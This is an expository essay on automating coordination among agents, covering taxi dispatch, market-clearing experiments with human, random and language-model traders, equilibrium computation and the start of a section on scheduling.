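# Can AI Automate Coordination Between Agents, and Does That Take General Intelligence?

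## What coordination involves and what general intelligence means here

Coordination means fitting together actions that different people, firms or programs choose separately. Air traffic controllers, stock exchanges, school timetablers and the committees that write technical standards all do it. Computers already do much of this work. It is an open question how much of the rest they could take over, and whether a program would need the broad competence that people call general intelligence or could manage with something far more limited.

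*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". If no agent's action affects what another agent should do, there is nothing to coordinate. For separate agents, coordination therefore means managing the dependencies between the actions they choose so that those actions fit together.

### A city's taxis

Coordination usually involves six tasks: stating the goal, gathering private information, computing an outcome, giving people a reason to comply, settling on one of several workable patterns, and dealing with unforeseen events. Coordinating a city's taxis, for example, requires all six.

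Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GenMatch*, describe how dispatch works at the ride-hailing company DiDi. Short pickups, few cancellations and high revenue pull in different directions, so somebody has to state the goal. DiDi's staff do this with a value function, a formula that gives each possible pairing of a passenger with a driver a single score. At fixed intervals the program collects the waiting passengers and free drivers and discards pairs that are too far apart or break some other rule. For each remaining pair it predicts how likely the driver is to accept and how likely either side is to cancel, and these predictions feed the score. Write $w_{ij}$ for the score of passenger $i$ with driver $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the program pairs them and 0 if it does not. The computation is then

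$$\max \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}x_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{j} x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for each passenger}, \quad \sum_{i} x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{for each driver.}$$

The Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, a standard matching method, finds an optimal matching of drivers to passengers. Considering everyone at once can shorten the total driving time. Suppose driver A is two minutes from passenger 1 and three from passenger 2, while driver B is four minutes from passenger 1 and twelve from passenger 2. Greedy matching, which sends the nearest car first, pairs A with passenger 1 and B with passenger 2, for a total of fourteen minutes. Swapping the passengers reduces the total to seven. When Liu and colleagues replayed logs from three cities, a dispatcher that matched greedily had a completion ratio 1.3 to 2.4 per cent lower than one using Kuhn–Munkres.

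DiDi uses predictions in place of information it cannot observe. A driver knows whether she is about to go home and which district she would like to end up in. This is private information, meaning something one participant knows, such as her own costs or wishes, that others cannot observe directly. Friedrich Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge concerns this kind of information. Instead of guessing, a company can ask. *Ridesharing with Driver Location Preferences* (2019) proposes a stage in which drivers report the places they prefer, and it adjusts matching and prices to align their incentives.

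A good assignment doesn't help if the driver declines it. In *Driver Surge Pricing*, Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019) studied the extra pay that drivers get when demand exceeds the supply of cars. Under the older, multiplicative rule, a multiplier of 1.6 adds $6 to a $10 fare and $30 to a $50 fare. They proved that drivers can earn more under this rule by refusing short trips during a surge and long trips outside it, since a long ordinary trip may make a driver miss the next surge. Uber changed the rule so that a surge adds a flat sum, such as $7.80, regardless of the trip's length, with some adjustment for very long trips. In the model, and in data from another ride-hailing service, RideAustin, the flat sum came closer to making it most profitable for drivers to accept every trip. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber, so the empirical results call for some caution, though anyone can check the proof.

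Other patterns on the road need no dispatcher. Traffic can keep left or right, and either works as long as everyone does the same. When traffic lights fail, drivers can treat the junction as a four-way stop and take turns.

That last pattern was severely tested on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but the cars also sometimes asked a human employee to confirm, under a protocol that dated from early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many requests arrived together that replies came late and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo told a hearing that about 70 people handle such requests at any one time for the whole fleet, according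 to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, so each person covered roughly 36 cars, which had been enough in smaller outages.

CBS News also reported 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections. It gave a second cause, the failure of the mobile network, which cut cars off from the company. People then restored coordination themselves. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the mayor texting Waymo's chief executive that one of her cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service that evening and later gave its cars more information about regional outages.

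No set of instructions can specify in advance what to do in every circumstance. Economists call an agreement with this limitation an incomplete contract. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, draw a close analogy between such contracts and the goals that developers give AI systems, which are incomplete for much the same reason.

### How much coordination a dependency needs

Malone and Crowston sorted dependencies by type and listed common ways to manage each. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) takes four of their types and adds an estimate of how much agents must check with one another before acting. The test is whether agents could work independently and then merge their results without breaking a rule. For example, two dispatchers working separately might send the same car to different passengers. Each decision is valid alone, but together they break the rule of one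 passenger per car.

| Dependency | Example with taxis | Common ways to manage it | Checking between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Two passengers want one car | First come first served, priority order, budgets, a manager's decision, bidding | Full |
| Producer and consumer | A car must finish one trip before it starts the next | Notification, sequencing, tracking | Order only |
| Simultaneity | Two cars must not enter a junction at once | Scheduling, synchronisation | Often full |
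| Task and subtask | A company divides a city into districts | Choosing the goal, splitting it up | None |

The "none" in the bottom row applies only to the agents who carry out the subtasks. Somebody still has to split the task well, and that may be the hard part. The paper presents the mapping as a useful correspondence with exceptions.

### Shared and conflicting interests

Dependencies are easier to manage when everyone wants the same thing. One example is two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road. Each cell gives driver A's payoff, then driver B's, in made-up units.

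| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant would gain by changing only their own choice. The road game has two obvious equilibria, one where both drivers keep left and one where both keep right, and the drivers don't care which they get. Their only difficulty is guessing what the other will do, which they could avoid by talking beforehand or following a painted arrow.

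Now suppose two drivers work the same district, and each can accept every request or only the well-paid ones. The payoffs are again invented, but Garg and Nazerzadeh describe the same pattern, in which a driver who rejects poor trips gains at the expense of the colleagues who receive them, and the service becomes less reliable.

| | B accepts all | B picks |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts all** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
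| **A picks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each driver earns more by picking, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to pick, which leaves each with 2 when each could have had 3 if neither picked. Promising beforehand not to pick does not help much, because either driver would profit from breaking the promise. Something has to change the payoffs, as Uber tried to do with its new pay rule.

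Some authors use the word "coordination" only for the first sort of problem. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) treats choosing a side of the road as coordination, and keeping to that side when it would be quicker to swerve out and overtake as cooperation. Malone and Crowston use the word more broadly, to include managing conflicting interests. Their usage suits the question of automation better, because a program that computed perfect plans would not have coordinated anything if nobody followed them.

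Malone and Crowston also thought that conflict was mostly a human problem, since a programmer usually has complete control over a program module's incentives. That was reasonable in 1994, but developers now train AI agents instead of writing out their goals, and Hadfield and Koh point out that nobody can be sure what such agents are optimising. A group of programs may therefore need incentives, or something that serves the same purpose, as much as a group of drivers does.

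### Narrow, general-purpose and generally intelligent

A narrow system is a program that performs one kind of task in a form fixed in advance and cannot take on a new kind without being rebuilt. Such a system can still be sophisticated. GenMatch, which Liu and colleagues built at DiDi, is a neural network that replaces the separate steps of prediction, scoring and matching with one learned model. In 14-day live tests in three cities, it raised the completion ratio by 3.86 per cent and cut average pickup time by 1.84 per cent compared with the Kuhn–Munkres pipeline. DiDi was testing its own product, though on real traffic. GenMatch builds its answer piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, but it can only pair passengers with drivers. If it produces a malformed answer or takes too long, the older dispatch engine takes over.

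A general-purpose model is a trained model, such as a large language model, that attempts many kinds of tasks from instructions alone, though it may not do all of them well. General intelligence is a stronger property, the ability to handle new kinds of problems across most cognitive work about as well as capable people do.

The strongest models of late 2026 are general-purpose. Developers use them to build the kind of agent Hadfield and Koh describe, which takes a broad instruction, forms a plan and carries it out. Researchers dispute whether any of these models is generally intelligent, partly because they disagree about where the threshold lies.

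### Three places where intelligence might be needed

Coordination might require general intelligence in the participants, the mechanism or the designer, so asking whether it takes general intelligence is ambiguous until we specify which. The participants are the people, firms or programs whose actions need to fit together. The mechanism is the rules, and any program that runs them, that turn what participants report or do into an outcome. The designer is whoever chooses the mechanism's goal and rules and repairs it when circumstances change.

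In the taxi case, the role of general intelligence differs among the drivers, the dispatch mechanism and its designers. A DiDi driver is generally intelligent, but the dispatch system only requires her to accept or decline rides. The mechanism is narrow, whether it uses Kuhn–Munkres or GenMatch. The designers are people, and their work is open-ended. They noticed that a pay rule rewarded refusals, worked out why, and wrote a new one. GenMatch learns its scoring from data, but people still chose completed rides as its examples of success.

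During the blackout, human drivers and police officers could improvise at dark junctions, while the robotaxis relied on a small human staff who could not keep up. The participants may have needed broader competence, or they may have needed only a better rule. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor interviewed by CBS News, said the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and blamed the regulators who required one. Waymo's own remedy, more information about outages, was also a fix made by the designer. The evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the number of dead traffic lights.

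Whoever or whatever fills the designer's role has to keep making repairs of this kind. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo was ordered off the state's freeways in November after encounters with construction zones.

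People who work on language-model agents, which act over many steps and exchange messages, differ on where the intelligence needed for coordination lies. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) places it in the agents themselves. It says that if one agent announces that it will summarise the meeting notes, another will understand that it should leave them alone, so no formal protocol is necessary. This example is easy because the announcement is public and the task has a clear name.

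Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report an experiment in dividing a fixed budget among the stages of a project, such as planning, coding and testing. In one arrangement, a language model splits the budget directly. In the other, the model only estimates how much quality each amount would produce at each stage, and a conventional optimisation algorithm splits the budget. The second arrangement kept more of the quality achievable with an unlimited budget, and its lead grew as budgets tightened and projects became harder. Talgam-Cohen also co-wrote the underlying study, so independent replication would be useful. The result suggests that a mechanism can use a general-purpose model for judgement and a narrow algorithm for the arithmetic.

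Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the agents, the information they can access and the structure that connects them. They tested different structures on 100 forecasting questions, keeping the language model and tools the same. No difference between any two structures remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study is more useful for showing how to isolate the effect of structure than for showing which structure is best. Their scheme doesn't include the designer because they filled that role themselves.

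### The rival answers

One view is that rules can replace intelligence, so with a good enough mechanism, narrow systems could do nearly all the work, perhaps as a collection of separate services like those Eric Drexler has proposed. The opposing view is that coordination needs a generally intelligent coordinator to interpret vague goals and respond to events the rules don't cover. A third view, compatible with either, is that some limits apply to any coordinator, however intelligent, because they come from mathematics or from what the participants want.

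## Clearing a market

A market for a single good offers the strongest support for the view that rules can replace intelligence. Buyers and sellers each know only what a deal is worth to themselves, yet a simple procedure can match the right buyers with the right sellers. Economists have run this procedure in laboratories since the late 1950s, first with people, then with trading programs and recently with language models. Because the rules have changed little, comparing these experiments gives a fair idea of how much the results depend on the traders.

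### Two ways to match buyers and sellers

Vernon Smith, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, published the standard experiment in 1962. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government, describes his method. Smith split volunteers into buyers and sellers and privately gave each a limit price. Buyers could not pay more than their limit, and he told sellers not to accept less than theirs. Traders earned the difference between their limit and the agreed price, or nothing if they made no deal.

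His baseline design had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each able to trade one unit per round. The limits on both sides ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of $0.25.

A call auction handles such a market in one go. Everyone submits an offer without seeing the others. A program sorts the buyers' bids from highest to lowest and the sellers' asks from lowest to highest, pairs them off in that order, and stops at the first pair whose bid is below the ask. All the trades then happen at one price, at which the number of units wanted equals the number on offer. If everyone reports their true limit, which they may have reason not to do, Smith's market comes out like this:

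| Pair | Buyer's limit | Seller's limit | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 |
| 4 | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| 5 | $2.25 | $1.75 | $0.50 |
| 6 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| 7 | $1.75 | $2.25 | −$0.50 |

Trading stops after six pairs because the seventh would lose 50 cents. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so $2.00 is the competitive equilibrium price, where supply equals demand. The gains total $7.50, the most any set of trades can produce. The sixth trade adds nothing to that total because the buyer's and seller's limits are both $2.00.

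Almost every major financial market instead uses a continuous double auction, in which anyone can make an offer at any time. The exchange displays the highest bid and the lowest ask, and in a common version each new offer has to improve on the best one from its own side. Suppose the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.40. A buyer with a limit of $3.25 raises the bid to $2.10. A seller with a limit of $1.25 then asks for $2.05, which is below the standing bid, so the two trade immediately at $2.10, the price of the earlier offer. These two then leave the market, and the others keep trading.

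This is quick, but it can let in traders who should have stayed out. Suppose the buyer with a limit of $1.75 gets a deal with the $0.75 seller, and the $3.25 buyer, who would otherwise have traded with that seller, buys from the seller with a limit of $2.25. Both sides profit from each deal. If the remaining five pairs trade as in the table, the market makes seven deals instead of six, but the gains fall to $7.00. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (Niu and Parsons, 2018) points out that a call auction avoids this, because anyone who gets a deal has made at least as competitive an offer as anyone who doesn't.

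Economists use two measures to judge the result. Allocative efficiency is the gains realised as a share of the largest gains possible, so the market with seven deals scores 7.00/7.50, or 93 per cent. Smith's coefficient $\alpha$ measures how far prices differ from the equilibrium price. It is the square root of the average squared difference between each deal's price and the equilibrium price, expressed as a percentage of the equilibrium price. If every deal in Smith's market were 20 cents above or below the equilibrium price, $\alpha$ would be 10.

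People do well on both measures. In Smith's first experiment, $\alpha$ fell from 11.8 in the first round to 3.5 in the fifth. According to Foresight, human traders typically get close to 100 per cent efficiency after a round or two. None of the traders knows the equilibrium price beforehand.

### Traders that quote at random

In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested whether this depends on the traders' good sense. Ladley (2012) reviews the experiment in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. They set up continuous double auctions with 12 traders each, under five patterns of supply and demand. The traders were graduate business students in one version and programs in the other two. Each program picked a random whole number between 1 and 200 and quoted it as its price. Gode and Sunder called the programs zero-intelligence traders because they had no memory and used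 no information about the market.

The only difference between the two kinds of program was that "unconstrained" traders could quote any price in the range, while "constrained" traders drew from just the prices that would not cause them a loss.

| Traders | Allocative efficiency | Did prices converge? |
|---|---|---|
| People | Close to 99% | Yes |
| Random, with a no-loss rule | Close to 99% | Yes |
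| Random, without it | About 90% at best | No |

Random quotes lead to the right price because the auction rules and the no-loss rule tend to make the pairs with the most to gain trade early. In Smith's market, a no-loss buyer with a limit of $3.25 draws bids from a wide range and will often hold the best bid, while a buyer with a limit of $0.75 can never bid more than that. The same holds in reverse for sellers. The traders left over have limits close to $2.00, so they can only agree on prices close to $2.00.

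Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency comes more from the market's structure than from the traders' strategy. This conclusion needs several qualifications.

The no-loss rule accounts for much of the result, and it is debatable whether the rule is part of the market. The programmer enforced it in the simulation, but a real exchange can't because it doesn't know anyone's limit. Participants have to turn down losing deals themselves, which takes very little intelligence. The gap between the last two rows of the table measures the effect of doing so.

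Cliff and Bruten raised a more damaging objection in the late 1990s. They showed mathematically, and then by replicating the simulations, that random traders find the equilibrium price only when the supply and demand curves have suitable shapes, as Gode and Sunder's happened to. Prices miss the equilibrium when one curve is much steeper than the other, or when both are flat and one side has too many traders. For example, if six buyers would each pay up to $2.00 and eleven sellers each have costs of $0.50, competition between sellers should push the price down to about $0.50. Random no-loss traders will instead strike deals anywhere from $0.50 to $2.00, so the average price stays well above $0.50.

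Foresight, which Cliff co-authored, adds that such markets would also score badly on efficiency, but that doesn't always follow. In the example above, each deal creates $1.50 whatever the price, so random traders could capture all the gains while getting the price completely wrong. A market can also get the price right and still be inefficient.

Efficiency also doesn't measure how profits are divided among traders. At the equilibrium price, Smith's $3.25 buyer should earn $1.25. Gode and Sunder measured how far each trader's profit was from its equilibrium level and found the largest deviations among the unconstrained programs. Profits in the human markets also moved weakly towards equilibrium levels over successive days, while those in the random markets did not, which suggests that people were using memory or strategy. In a 1994 follow-up study, random traders needed more quotes per deal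 than people did, which hardly matters in a simulation but would matter a good deal in a market where quoting takes time.

Sunder later took a more moderate position than the slogan "zero intelligence" suggests. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), he writes that some important market outcomes depend little on the traders' intelligence, while others are sensitive to it.

### A little more than zero

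Cliff wrote a program called ZIP, for zero-intelligence-plus, to address these failures. Each ZIP trader sets its price by applying a profit margin to its limit. A seller with a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10 per cent asks for $2.20. The trader uses a few if-then rules to decide when to raise or lower its margin, based on recent offers and deals, and a standard learning formula to calculate by how much. ZIP traders converged on the equilibrium in the markets where random traders had not.

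Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut independently produced a more elaborate program, now known as GD. It uses recent trading to estimate how likely the other side is to accept each possible price, then quotes the price with the highest expected profit. For a buyer with limit $v$, that means choosing $p$ to maximise

$$(v-p)\times \Pr(\text{a seller accepts } p).$$

Both programs are narrow systems, yet versions of them consistently made significantly more money than people in an IBM experiment. *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) was the first study to put people and programs in the same market. The result surprised the researchers, because people and programs had each come close to perfect efficiency when trading among themselves. Trades in the mixed markets also stayed far from the equilibrium price, which had not happened when either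 group traded alone.

This shows that a narrow program can outdo a generally intelligent person at trading, but not that it trades more wisely. Foresight reports newer experiments in which buyers and sellers received their orders gradually instead of all at once, and the programs no longer had a clear lead. Foresight attributes their advantage in the earlier experiments mainly to speed, and possibly also to those experiments' artificial design.

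More sophisticated learning has not reliably won either. De Luca and Cliff reported in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions* that a newer learning program, Adaptive-Aggressive, dominated in markets with people. But *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Cliff, 2022) describes later trials in which two programs that do not learn could beat it, depending on the circumstances. One quotes its own limit, and the other improves on the best current offer by the smallest possible amount.

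One trader's success is weak evidence of how well a market works, as an older contest shows. In the early 1990s the Santa Fe Institute offered $10,000 in prizes for trading programs, and a very simple one, now called Kaplan's Sniper, won. It waits until the best bid and ask are close together, or until time is nearly up, and then takes the deal. The Sniper profits because other traders do the work of finding a price. If every trader is a Sniper, nobody trades until the last moment, and the rush of deals at the end doesn't find the equilibrium.

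Engineers have used the same procedure without human traders. At Xerox's PARC laboratory, programs representing 53 offices bought and sold air from the air-conditioning system. According to Foresight, this gave a better distribution of temperatures than the conventional controller and used fewer resources.

### Language models in Smith's market

A language model can read the rules, remember past rounds and reason about what others will do, so it might trade at least as well as a student volunteer. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Smith's baseline design. Each market contained copies of a single model, either GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was run ten times for five rounds. All three models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have come out since.

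A round lasted 300 turns. On each turn the program picked a trader at random from those that had not yet made a deal, showed it the market's history and its own history, and let it make an offer or pass. The instructions were to maximise profit, without guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of making no deal. The table gives efficiency in per cent, and the models' figures are averages over ten runs. Smith's data do not include efficiency figures.

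| Round | GPT-5.4 efficiency | GPT-5.4 α | GPT-5.4 mini efficiency | GPT-5.4 mini α | Gemini 3.1 Pro efficiency | Gemini 3.1 Pro α | Smith's people α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 20.1 | 79 | 27.6 | 83 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 59 | 22.1 | 86 | 18.2 | 70 | 20.6 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 56 | 18.6 | 89 | 12.6 | 66 | 25.7 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 36 | 18.8 | 89 | 13.6 | 58 | 20.9 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 67 | 15.6 | 91 | 11.7 | 72 | 28.1 | 3.5 |

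Prices were more scattered than in Smith's experiment in every round, for every model. Only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily, as people do, and by the fifth round its prices were about as scattered as those of Smith's volunteers in their first. A market can work badly even when its average price is good. In GPT-5.4's first round, the average price was exactly $2.00, but there were only 2.6 trades per round and the traders missed more than half of the possible gains.

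The cause was haggling. Most offers improved on the previous one by a single cent, which protects the trader's profit but lets someone else beat the offer by another cent. Closing a one-dollar gap this way takes 100 offers, a third of the round, for one trade. GPT-5.4 traders almost never accepted an offer until the gap had closed, whereas Gemini traders would accept one with a gap of about 50 cents remaining. Buyers in the GPT-5.4 mini markets accepted with about 25 cents remaining, and nearly 40 per cent of their improved bids were more than 25 cents higher than the previous bid. The smallest model did best largely because half of its traders were more willing to concede on price.

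Struski and colleagues compared only two model sizes from one family and say their design can't isolate the effect of size, so the result doesn't establish that smaller models trade better in general. They also acknowledge that more turns might have helped GPT-5.4, but a market that takes much longer than a human one to reach the same point is still worse until it gets there.

Their study also didn't test random traders on the same schedules, a control that would have been easy to add. Smith's supply and demand curves are mirror images of each other, so from Cliff's analysis one would expect random no-loss traders to do well on them. If they did, the language models' intelligence would be doing harm in this market. Gode and Sunder's 99 per cent can't show how well random traders would do here, because it comes from different schedules with different time limits.

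The results also affect the search for pricing programs that collude. Struski and colleagues warn that prices above the competitive level and repeated one-cent undercutting can appear simply because the models trade badly.

### Changing the rules or the information

If language models trade badly under one set of rules, a designer can try another. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the traders and their price limits the same and varied only the form of the market. Four buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The maximum total gain was 120, from three trades. He used GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025, and ran ten markets of five rounds for each model under each set of rules.

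| Rules | Average efficiency | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Call auction | 88.6% | 63.8–100.0% |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | 35.2–89.1% |
| Sellers post prices, buyers choose | 66.5% | 54.8–74.8% |
| Buyers post prices, sellers choose | 66.2% | 51.1–85.8% |
| Random pairs, one proposal each | 56.4% | 33.2–81.0% |

Traders have the least to do in the call auction, where they only name a price and the program does the matching. That is probably why it had the highest average score. Gemini rose from 35.2 per cent in the continuous auction to a perfect score in the call auction, but Claude Sonnet fell from 81.4 to 63.8 per cent, so no set of rules was best for every model. GPT-5 beat its smaller version in the continuous auction, by 89.1 to 80.4 per cent, which is another reason to distrust any rule about size. However, Chupilkin's continuous auction gave each trader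 only one turn per round, and his figures are not comparable with those of Struski and colleagues.

A designer can also decide what the participants see. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found that traders who know more often do no better. In one of the paper's experiments, three buyers and three sellers each made a single sealed offer, and the program matched them in a kind of call auction, with each pair trading at the midpoint of its two offers. Traders with coarse information knew their own limit and how the buyers and the sellers ranked, while traders with full information knew everybody's exact limit.

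Full information cut Claude Opus 5.5's realised gains from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent of the maximum, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5's fell by less than two percentage points. The offers still ranked the traders almost perfectly. In the cases with the largest falls, the markets would have captured over 99 per cent of the gains if every profitable pair had traded. But sellers asked for more and buyers mostly offered less, so profitable pairs failed to trade.

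Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller's cost is 20. Any price in between would benefit both, but they trade only if the bid is at least as high as the ask. A buyer who knows the seller's cost may bid 40, while a seller who knows the buyer's value may ask 80. They then don't trade, and lose a combined gain of 80. With one offer each and no conversation, they are like two drivers who must pick the same side of the road, except that each would prefer a different side. More intelligence doesn't obviously help, but a chance to revise their offers might.

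Information had the opposite effect in another of their experiments, where two agents bartered several resources. With only two resources, the agents often needed no more than a ranking of the other side's preferences. With ten resources, there were so many possible exchanges that knowing the other side's exact values raised the realised gains for nine of the ten models. What a mechanism should reveal therefore depends on how hard it is to find a good deal compared with agreeing on its terms.

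### Many goods at once

In a market with a single good, if the price is too high, there are more sellers than buyers and it should fall, and if it is too low, it should rise. In a real economy, each good affects the demand for others, so it is less obvious that the same procedure works for all of them together. The evidence from random traders is mixed. Ladley describes one study in which efficiency dropped when the traders could take part in several linked markets, and another in which they came close to the competitive outcome in an economy with two goods.

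Léon Walras, a nineteenth-century economist, imagined an auctioneer who calls out a price for every good and asks people how much they would buy and sell at those prices. The auctioneer then raises the price of any good in short supply and lowers the price of any good in surplus. Nobody trades until supply equals demand for every good. Any computer could run this procedure, but in 1960 Herbert Scarf showed that it can go on forever without reaching that balance.

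His example has three people and three goods. Person 1 owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. Person 2 owns good 2 and wants equal amounts of goods 2 and 3. Person 3 owns good 3 and wants equal amounts of goods 3 and 1. With prices $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, person 1 can afford $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$ units of each good she wants. Adding up the demand for good 1 and subtracting the single unit that exists gives its shortage:

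$$z_1=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}+\frac{p_3}{p_3+p_1}-1.$$

The formulas for $z_2$ and $z_3$ follow the same pattern. If the three prices are equal, every shortage is zero and the economy is in equilibrium. If the prices start at 2, 1 and 1, good 1 is in balance, good 2 is short by one sixth of a unit, and good 3 has a surplus of one sixth of a unit. The auctioneer raises the second price and lowers the third. That creates a surplus of good 1, so its price begins to fall, and good 2 soon becomes the most expensive. Later good 3 becomes the most expensive, and then good 1 does again.

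A short calculation shows that the prices never settle down. If each price changes at a rate equal to the shortage of its good, then $p_1^2+p_2^2+p_3^2$ stays constant, because people spend exactly what they earn. Multiplying out shows that the product $p_1p_2p_3$ also stays constant. For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the three prices are equal, which is the equilibrium. Prices that start unequal have a smaller product, and because that product never changes, they can never reach the equilibrium.

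In Scarf's example, the auctioneer's procedure fails to reach equilibrium because people want goods that go together. Arrow, Block and Hurwicz proved in 1959 that the procedure reaches equilibrium from any starting point if the goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one always increases demand for the others, as a rise in the price of tea may increase demand for coffee. The good whose price is highest relative to its equilibrium value is expensive compared with everything else, so people switch away from it, supply exceeds demand, and its price falls. By the same reasoning, the price that is lowest relative to its equilibrium value rises. The highest and lowest ratios therefore move closer until all the prices are in their equilibrium proportions.

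Many goods are complements rather than substitutes. A haulier needs both a lorry and a driver, and an airline needs both a take-off slot and a landing slot. In electricity markets, a power station may also cost a lot to start up, so price adjustment alone does not coordinate these markets.

### How hard is it to find the prices?

In Scarf's example, anyone who sees the whole economy can tell that equal prices would clear the markets. The auctioneer fails because he looks only at shortages. A more capable mechanism could collect everybody's preferences and compute the prices, and Scarf published an algorithm for this in 1967. For some economies, though, nobody knows a fast way to compute them.

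The theory behind this concerns problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. In one such problem, one-way arrows connect a vast number of points. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out, so the arrows form separate chains and loops. You are given a point where a chain begins, and you have to find another point where a chain begins or ends. There must be one, because the chain you start on has to end somewhere. A short program will tell you the neighbours of any point. Following the arrows always works, but with $2^{100}$ points it could take a computer about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

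In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, the class of problems that can be translated into this search. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if it is as hard as any other there, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. "Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In 2006 Chen and Deng proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. In the same year Codenotti, Saberi, Varadarajan and Ye showed how to turn such games into economies of people who want goods in fixed proportions, as Scarf's do. Finding equilibrium prices for those economies is therefore at least as hard as finding equilibria of the games.

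Most computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists, although nobody has proved that it is impossible. If they are right, even a superintelligent program running on an ordinary computer would have no fast method, because the claim covers every program that such a computer could run. Traders would not be able to find the equilibrium quickly and reliably by haggling either, because a programmer could copy what they did and so produce a fast method.

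The result applies to the worst cases, though, and intelligence can still help in other cases. Fast methods exist for markets with gross substitutes. A clever program or economist might notice that a particular economy has some other convenient structure, or find prices that leave only small shortages. Clearing Smith's market only requires sorting two lists of eleven numbers.

### What the traders, the rules and the designer contribute

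To clear a market for a single good, participants only have to turn down losing deals and, if the supply and demand curves are awkwardly shaped, adjust their prices a little as ZIP does. They don't need general intelligence, and the results with language models suggest that it may not even help if it comes with a reluctance to close a deal.

A market mechanism can make up for some of the abilities its participants lack, such as memory. Ladley describes simulations by Bollerslev and Domowitz in which random traders with no memory used an order book, a list that keeps old offers open after each trade. Prices were steadier when the list was longer.

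People still had to invent the order book. In 1997, Gode and Sunder returned to the double auction and changed its rules one at a time to find out which ones made it efficient. Several rounds of negotiation reduced the number of missed deals. Public offers and binding contracts helped to keep out traders who would displace better ones. Collecting all the offers before trading raised efficiency further but made the market slower to find a price. Choosing among these rules means choosing between goals as well as methods, and so far people have mostly made those choices. Foresight mentions a contest in which researchers entered programs that set the rules of a market, so parts of the work can be automated, at least when someone else has decided how to measure success.

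Designing a market is harder when buyers need certain goods together. One remedy is to let them bid for packages, such as a take-off slot with a matching landing slot, so that nobody ends up with only part of what they need. The exchange then has to decide which combination of overlapping bids to accept, which is also a hard problem in the worst case.

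## Scheduling

Price adjustment works poorly when activities have to happen together or in a fixed order, so many organisations compute a schedule instead. A schedule assigns each task a time and the resources it needs, such as a machine or a nurse. It is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, for example that a nurse can't work on two wards at once, or that a factory has to weld a car body before painting it. A feasible schedule is optimal if no other feasible schedule does better on the objective, which is often to finish the last task as early as possible.

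### From two machines to three

Some scheduling problems are as easy as sorting a list. Suppose three jobs each have to go through machine 1 and then machine 2.

| Job | Hours on machine 1 | Hours on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 |

Selmer Johnson published a rule for this case in 1954. The scheduler finds the shortest time in the table and places that job as early as possible if the time is on machine 1, or as late as possible if it is on machine 2. The scheduler then crosses the job out and repeats. Here B goes first because it needs only one hour on machine 1, A goes last because it needs only two hours on machine 2, and C goes in between.

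| Order | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
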